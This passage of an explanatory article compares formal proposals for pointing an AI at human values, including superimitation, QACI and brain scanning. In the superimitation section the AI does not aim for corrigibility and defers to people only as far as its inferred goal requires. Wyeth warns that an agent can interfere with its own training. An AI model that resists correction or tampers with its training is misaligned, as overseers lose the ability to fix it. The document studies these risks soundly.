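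The answer shows that a defence can exist even when there are many possible attacks. But cryptographers first had to define exactly what an attacker can do, and the conjecture's definitions of agent, user and influence are still informal. Kosoy also says that the conjecture may hold only for agents with similar goals. Proving that the AI adopts the user's goal would then require assuming that it already had, although she thinks there might be a way around this. The conjecture also applies only if the user reasons as a physicalist. If people are Cartesian agents, she would consider the transcartesian design described earlier.

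### Whether and when to build it

An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Superimitation does not aim for this. Once the AI was confident that it had found its user, it would defer to them only as far as their inferred goal required. Kosoy doubts that corrigibility is a natural enough concept to define, and she is relatively pessimistic about approaches that depend on it.

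If a user wants people to go on making their own decisions, that is part of the user's goal, so an AI that has inferred the goal correctly would respect it. But people want to be able to correct an AI mainly in case it has inferred the goal incorrectly. Kosoy thinks a weaker safeguard, the Hippocratic principle, might be feasible. It is meant to prevent an AI from making catastrophic mistakes out of ignorance. The AI would still need a roughly correct idea of what its user considers a catastrophe.

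In 2026 Wyeth and Kosoy disagreed publicly about when to build such a system. Wyeth thinks the relation between an AI and the person it serves is too complicated to write down, so the AI has to learn it. But the AI would have to act competently to learn what people want, and a competent agent can interfere with its own training. He described superimitation as an attempt to write the relation down, based on assumptions that very few people understand well enough to question. He hoped that Kosoy and Appel would not decide on their own that they had succeeded and try to build a superintelligence.

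Kosoy replied, for herself and her organisation CORAL, that she hopes to build one on this basis, but only under several conditions. The theory must be much more developed. Researchers must reduce its assumptions to a simple core, study what follows from them, and connect them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. They must also build small versions and examine them with tools from the theory. Finally, it must be impossible to wait for stronger evidence because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and will not agree to pause.

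Kosoy added that her group welcomes criticism and would support a global moratorium that applied to itself. Without a moratorium, the group doesn't promise to wait for an academic consensus, which she expects never to come. These conditions are much stricter than a bare claim to have solved the problem, but they don't specify how much evidence would be enough. The group would also apparently judge for itself whether it had met them, so Wyeth's worry about a unilateral decision remains.

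### QACI: a goal defined by a stored answer

Leake and Persson (2023), of the research organisation Orthogonal, look for data rather than an agent. In their proposal, QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), a person receives a question stored in a computer file, thinks about it for a while and stores an answer. The AI's goal depends on the answer this person would have stored if the file had contained a different question.

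The different question might be "return a good scoring of actions". The person answers with a mathematical expression that gives each of the AI's possible actions a score between 0 and 1, and the AI takes the action it expects to score highest. The expression can also refer to answers the person would have given to further questions, so the person could divide a hard problem into a thousand parts and combine the answers. None of these conversations has to take place, because the AI only has to make good guesses about what their results would have been.

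The definition starts with a hypothesis about the whole universe, written as an input to a universal quantum Turing machine. This machine is a mathematical model of a computer that can run any quantum algorithm, presumably including one that simulates our physics. Later states of the universe have less weight, in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps. A state after 1,000 steps has about a millionth of the first state's weight, whereas it would have only about 10<sup>−301</sup> of that weight if the weight halved at every step.

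Within each universe, a pair of programs locates the file. The program *f* splits a complete state of the world, ω, into the contents of the file and everything else, τ. The program *g* combines τ with any contents of the same length to form a world. If the world were just the six bits 101100 and the file were the first three, *f* would return 101 and 100. Using *g* to replace the question, 101, with 010 would give the world 010100.

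Many pairs of programs can find the same file, so Leake and Persson give each pair a weight. For a file of *n* bits, it is essentially

$$K(f,g)\;\delta(\omega)\;\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{b'}\frac{S\big(\omega,\,g(b',\tau)\big)}{R_f+R_g}$$

*K*(*f*, *g*) is higher for simpler pairs, and δ(ω) is the weight of the state in which they find the file. The rest of the formula is an average over all the contents *b*′ the file could have had. *S* measures how much history the actual world shares with the altered one, and *R<sub>f</sub>* and *R<sub>g</sub>* are the running times of the two programs. The formula favours simple, fast programs that change the file and little else. For each pair, it counts only the states with the highest weight. This is meant to select the occurrence closest in time, so that nobody can change which location is selected by making another copy of the file later.

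Two more files help identify the right place. Someone stores the first before the question exists, and the second after the question exists but before launching the AI. Both contain a lot of information about the AI's situation. The definition finds the first file, looks for the question in that file's future, and requires the second file to come after the question. It then replaces the question with another and searches the future of the altered world for the answer.

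Nobody knows the answer in advance, so the search can't look for its exact contents. The stored answer must therefore begin with a signature, a long string calculated from the answer and the question together. The definition goes through every possible answer and checks whether the altered world contains that answer with the matching signature. Without the signature, a simple program could treat any text on the same computer as the answer, though one commenter saw no purpose in using cryptography here. The signature is 2<sup>31</sup> bits long, or about 268 megabytes, and calculating it is supposed to take too much computation for *f* and *g* to do themselves.

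### Why data is easier to find than diamonds

A designer can know every bit of a file without knowing what the computer is ultimately made of. A long file is also very unlikely to occur by chance, since the probability that 1,000 random bits match a given string is about 10<sup>−301</sup>. Files have no borderline cases like the carbon-14 diamond, because a string of bits either matches the original or doesn't. Leake and Persson can therefore use long files to identify a particular place and time in the universe.

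However, the exact contents don't determine which programs should read and replace them. Suppose *f* finds a backup copy of the question that nobody ever opens. Replacing the backup leaves the person with the original question. The signature protects against this mistake. An answer to the original question won't have the signature for the new one, so this location contributes nothing.

A pair of programs that changed too much would be harder to exclude. It might replace the question and alter the person's memory or mood, and the person would still return a properly signed answer. Such a pair has less weight if it is more complicated or leaves less of the past intact. But nobody has proved that the intended pair has more weight than all the unintended ones combined.

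Mu could also run a simulation that contains all the right files, do the compute-intensive calculation and supply its own answer. Leake and Persson call such cases hijacked simulations. They considered having the person return a utility function over worlds instead of scores for actions, in case this made the AI discount simulations where it could achieve little, but they weren't sure this would help. They also don't yet have a formal way to prevent *f*, *g* or the AI from calculating the signature itself.

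### What each proposal must locate and trust

Wyeth describes a more direct way of pointing to a person. A machine scans somebody's brain and runs the scan as a program, which can, in effect, pause the outside world to allow more time to think. Aiming the scanner at a person is enough to specify whose preferences count. Wyeth uses this to argue that the problem can be solved in principle. It isn't a practical plan, because he thinks that brain scanning is decades behind AI and that even the best neuroscientists probably couldn't yet write the code to run a scan.

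| Proposal | What it must locate | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld's formula | Every structure in the world at every time | The probabilities that link structures to goals, and the sum of all their utilities |
| Superimitation | One agent among the programs the universe runs | That the goal which best explains a person's behaviour is what they value |
| QACI | Four files, and a way to change one without disturbing the person | The person's judgment when answering |
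| Scanning a brain | One human body | The scan, the code that runs it and the person it creates |

QACI relies least on a theory of agents, because it never has to define what an agent is or infer a goal from behaviour. But it depends on a person to describe a good goal when asked. If they misunderstand the question or make a mistake in the mathematics, the AI will act on the answer anyway. Superimitation is meant to correct for such mistakes, but that requires distinguishing a mistake from an unusual preference.

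A commenter suggested to Wyeth that a language model might make this mathematics unnecessary, since a description of a person in ordinary words is far shorter than a formula. Wyeth agreed that this could be useful, but he worried that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, could make the model's use of words drift towards whatever earns the most reward.

A designer who had never heard of isotopes would do better under QACI or superimitation than under the earlier approaches. Under QACI, the person could read about carbon-14 before deciding whether it should count as diamond. Under superimitation, the AI would consider how the user would have acted after learning about isotopes. Neither approach requires the designer to foresee the question, but each could give a different answer if the AI located a different person.
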